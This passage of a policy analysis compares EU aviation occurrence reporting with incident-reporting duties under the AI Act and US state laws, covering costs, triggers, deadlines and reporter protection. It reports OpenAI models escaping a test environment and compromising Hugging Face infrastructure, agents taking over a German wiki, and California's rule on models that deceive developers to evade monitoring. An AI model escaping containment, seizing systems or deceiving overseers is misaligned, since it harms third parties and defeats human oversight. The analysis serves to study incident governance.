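The Commission said it could draw no firm conclusion about the regulation's effect on accidents, but also that the regulation had contributed "to some extent" to the fall in accidents. It based the second claim partly on better analysis of reports and better corrective action, although the same evaluation had found no improvement in analysis and follow-up. The argument is more plausible for EU-level work, where analysis did develop. In its public announcement, *Aviation safety* (2021), the Commission left out the uncertainty and presented a contribution to safety as a finding.

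Powel, an experienced official, called occurrence reporting "enormously effective" and part of the reason far fewer people die in air accidents than in the 1970s. This fits the logic of learning from near misses. But most of the decline in deaths came before 2015, so the decline supports occurrence reporting in general more than this particular regulation.

### Costs and benefits

The European Commission estimated the cost to the aviation industry at about €15.3 million in 2018. The annual cost to national authorities rose from about €2 million in 2014 to almost €8 million in 2019, and their extra work required about three full-time employees per state on average. EASA's costs rose by about €700,000 a year.

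The Commission estimated benefits of €66.48 million for 2015 to 2019 and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.14, meaning that each euro spent returned €1.14. The costs were extrapolated to the whole EU from 18 questionnaires. Three of these came from industry (a ground handler, a maintenance company and a manufacturer), and none came from an airline. The benefits included savings from a potential reduction in accidents and serious incidents, although the Commission could not establish this effect.

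The ratio is so close to 1 that the regulation's costs would have exceeded its benefits if the true benefits were only an eighth smaller than estimated. The Commission nevertheless wrote that the benefits "clearly outweigh" the costs. A better economic argument is that the system is cheap compared with the loss of a full airliner, so preventing even one such crash in a decade could justify the expense, though it is unknown whether the system has prevented one.

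## Applying the regulation's design to AI incidents

Several authors have proposed aviation as a model for reporting AI incidents, but they draw on different parts of it. Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, argues that reporting near misses, and learning how someone prevented the harm, would help avoid later incidents. Existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on press reports, which usually appear only after harm has occurred. The article's model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to a newsletter from its publisher, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). NASA runs that system for the US aviation regulator, and pilots use it voluntarily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the same system as an example of confidential reporting.

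*Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (Chatzipanagiotis, 2026) focuses more on what happens after a report. According to the summary in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the article calls for separating reporting from liability and for independent investigators. In EU aviation, Regulation 996/2010, not Regulation 376/2014, provides for the investigators.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest reference to Regulation 376/2014. The paper draws on 23 experts to study how to report security incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human involvement. It cites the regulation as proof that reporting can be mandatory without punishing the reporter, and suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI Act. It contrasts this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where companies'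 fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting.

The EU regulation makes reporting mandatory, whereas the US system is voluntary. The choice of model also affects who receives the reports. In the US they go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, but in the EU they go to authorities that also oversee the airlines.

### The duties in AI law

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two reporting duties. One applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which have sensitive uses such as recruitment. The other applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models behind products such as ChatGPT. California and New York have separate laws for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

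| Law | Who reports | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 376/2014 | Listed staff, then their organisation | 72 hours each |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
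| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developer | 72 hours |

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether any system is yet subject to it, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules in Chapter III of the Act that decide which systems are high-risk. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

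An authority could argue that the text already classifies systems as high-risk, and that this is enough for Article 73 to apply. A provider could answer that it has no duty as the maker of a high-risk system until the rules defining such systems apply. The provider's reading seems more natural, but it would leave the duty without effect for 16 months.

Official guidance is also late. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice from December 2025, still listed the guidance as work for 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft (European Commission, 2025) does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, which have a separate template.

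### What triggers a report

The AI Act's threshold is actual harm. Article 3(49), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
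- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" lets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident cover a broad range of causes, but one of four harms must still result. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker can take control of an AI agent without creating a serious incident, if none of these harms follows. Aviation's definition of an occurrence, by contrast, includes events that could have endangered someone.

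In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. One possible gap is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

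In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed a serious incident report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) found it hard to match that event to any of the four harms. The Commission did not say which provision the report was filed under.

Providers of general-purpose models can sign the Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories must take near misses into account when they identify risks and when they review their safety frameworks and model reports. But Hennis notes that the Code's reporting commitment covers only serious incidents. Competitors can therefore repeat a near miss that one developer has already learned from.

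California's law goes slightly further. Most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" requires injury or other harm, but a developer must also report when a model deceives it to evade controls or monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national AI governance, scores coverage of near misses separately from the existence of a legal duty to report. This is sensible because a country can have strict reporting deadlines and still learn nothing from near misses.

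### Who reports, how fast and to whom

In aviation, the person who notices an event has the first duty to report it. AI law places that duty on a company, usually the one that made the system (the provider), and no article of the AI Act requires individual employees to report as pilots must. The hospital, bank or ambulance service that uses the system (the deployer) is often the first to see a fault. Article 26(5) of the Act requires deployers to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report.

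The time limits also differ. A pilot has 72 hours to report, whether the event was a bird strike or a near collision. Under the European Commission's *Article 73* text, a provider has at most 15, 10 or 2 days, depending on the harm that resulted, and must report sooner if it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which can be read two ways. If the period can start when a deployer such as an ambulance service becomes aware, a provider who hears from it on day 12 of 15 has three days left. The quoted words could also apply only to deployers who file reports themselves, in which case the provider gets the full 15 days. Under either reading, a provider may send an incomplete report first.

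An airline normally reports to the authority that certified it, wherever the event happened. A provider of a high-risk AI system reports to the market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules, in each member state where the incident occurred. Those authorities must notify the Commission immediately. Systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model are an exception, because the AI Office supervises them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines under this exception. A chatbot maker with users in every member state can therefore deal with one EU body, much as some aviation organisations deal with EASA.

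### Protection, access and analysis

Article 73 of the AI Act has no equivalent of just culture. Under Article 87, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act, but an engineer who reports a dangerous error may not be alleging a breach. California's law likewise protects certain employees who raise serious safety concerns. Neither law has a rule like aviation's against punishing honest mistakes that become known only through a report.

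The Code states that providers of general-purpose models do not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident. This protection is much weaker than aviation's ban on using reports to attribute blame, because an authority can still use the facts in the report. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, companies that breach the duty to report high-risk incidents can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and affected users may also sue. Such fines encourage companies to report harm but not near misses, which they have no duty to report.

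Article 73 also creates no shared database like the European Central Repository. Reports reach national authorities and the Commission, but an authority in Portugal has no general right to search reports filed in Finland. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised annual summaries, similar to the yearly safety reviews that EU aviation authorities publish.

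After a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. This is faster than the three months aviation allows for a final analysis, but the purpose is to deal with one dangerous product. Aviation has a Network of Analysts to look for patterns in harmless events, but no body has that task for AI.

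The provider also knows far more about its system than the authority that has to check its findings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter which argues that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. The independent investigators that Chatzipanagiotis proposes would help with verification after serious harm. Near-miss reports from deployers could also help by giving authorities information that the provider does not control.

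### One emergency call under both designs

Suppose that in 2028 an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. A woman says her husband has collapsed but is "still breathing, sort of". Gasping is common in cardiac arrest, but the system treats it as normal breathing and puts the call low in the queue. A dispatcher listening to the call moves it to the top, and the ambulance arrives as quickly as it would have without the error.

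Under a scheme copied from aviation, the list of people who must report would include dispatchers, and the list of reportable events would include an AI system ranking a life-threatening call as non-urgent. The dispatcher would file a report within 72 hours, and the service would have another 72 to inform the authority. Suppose the service then searches its records and finds five similar calls, all with callers who described gasping as breathing. It tells dispatchers to ignore the ranking whenever someone has collapsed, and the provider starts work on a correction. A service abroad that uses the same system could find the report in a shared database.

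If the dispatcher had first accepted the ranking for a minute, the report would contain evidence of the dispatcher's own mistake. Without protection, the dispatcher would find it easiest to correct the queue and not report the error.

Aviation's risk scale can also be applied, although it was not designed for AI incidents. One person could have died, so the letter is I. The dispatcher's attention stopped the event, which counts 2. The two remaining barriers, late recovery (for example, if the caller rang back) and luck, count 1 each. The sum of 4 converts to 2, so the score is I2. But this score covers only a single call with one possible victim. If 40 services installed the same faulty update, the error could occur in all of them that night, so an AI scale would also have to include the number of copies of the system that share the fault.

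Under the AI Act, the system would be high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that classify emergency calls. Article 73 would still not apply, because nobody suffered harm. The service might have a duty under Article 26(5), which requires it to inform the provider and the authority and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. This rule can lead to reports of some near misses, but it depends on a judgement about the whole system. A service may hesitate to reach that judgement over one corrected call if it would then have to suspend use, whereas an airline can report a level bust without having to ground the aircraft.

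If the patient had died because of the ranking, the provider would have had to report the death within 10 days. If the software also counted as a medical device, Article 73(10) would limit the AI Act report to breaches of fundamental rights, and the death would fall under the rules on medical devices. The California and New York laws focus on severe risks from frontier models, so neither is likely to cover a misranked call, even a fatal one.

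### Objections to the transfer

The regulation protects employees who report mistakes, but it does not clearly give companies the same just culture protection. A scheme that did would be open to abuse. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a job, whereas a company may be protecting its profits. If an AI provider could avoid a fine by reporting, it might release a poorly tested system and file a report when someone got hurt. Pustozerova and colleagues do not address this difference when they apply the aviation example to Article 73, which places the duty to report on providers. The regulation shows that a legislature can combine a duty to report with protection for employees, but not that companies report more when authorities promise not to fine them. To copy it faithfully, AI law would have to let individual engineers and dispatchers report, and protect them, while their employers remained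 liable.

AI has no agreed list of reportable incidents and no licensed professions, whereas aviation has had decades to decide what a pilot must report. Industry has already criticised the AI Act's much shorter definition because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, many of its terms are vague or undefined. Defining incidents is even harder for general-purpose models. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that unexpected capabilities can create kinds of incident that nobody anticipated.

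An incomplete list of reportable events can still be useful. Aviation added information security events only in 2026, as Papageorgiou explains. Voluntary reports cover what the list omits. AI regulators could start with narrow uses, such as emergency calls, where staff already agree on what a dangerous error looks like. A law can also define mandatory reporters by role instead of by licence, as aviation does for the people who load baggage.

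Deciding what a report must contain is harder. A dispatcher can describe a wrong ranking, but an agent's failure may develop over hundreds of steps, with no single faulty component. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want reports to cover the agent's messages, memory, tool use and actual degree of autonomy. The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker alters an agent's memory gradually. Aviation reporting relies on a person's account, so it offers little guidance here.

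The public hears about air crashes, but a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never know that AI was involved. Keeping incident reports confidential could leave such people with no way to discover a pattern. But the case for confidentiality, like the case for protecting reporters, is strongest for near misses. A scheme could keep near-miss reports confidential and still require companies to notify people who were harmed and to publish serious incidents.

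Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for the public, for technical analysis and for courts. They would also replace written accounts with broad categories to protect privacy. Aviation's experience with over-anonymised reports under the 2003 directive is a reason to keep the written accounts in the version that analysts use.

An emergency call centre that takes 1,000 calls a day and corrects 1% of the rankings would produce 3,650 reports a year if it reported each correction. Aviation authorities handle far fewer events per user, and they still leave more than half of recent records without a risk score. AI regulators would have to be more selective. They could require individual reports only when an error might have killed or seriously injured someone, and collect the rest as monthly totals. Software could group reports with the same cause, but someone would still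 have to read enough of them to notice a new kind of failure.

**Lawsuits and enforcement.** CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, among other things. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Uuk reports that the European Commission has asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what changed as a result. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude from these inquiries that staff should write down as little as possible about near misses.

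Under aviation's approach, an authority could still examine a company's logs or interview witnesses, but it could not use a safety report to prove fault. OpenAI's wiki filing is weak evidence that fear of enforcement does not always prevent disclosure, because it is a single report about an event that became public. AI companies would also face a jurisdictional problem more often than European airlines do. An EU confidentiality rule would not by itself stop a US agency or court from demanding that an American company hand over its copy of a report kept at its headquarters.
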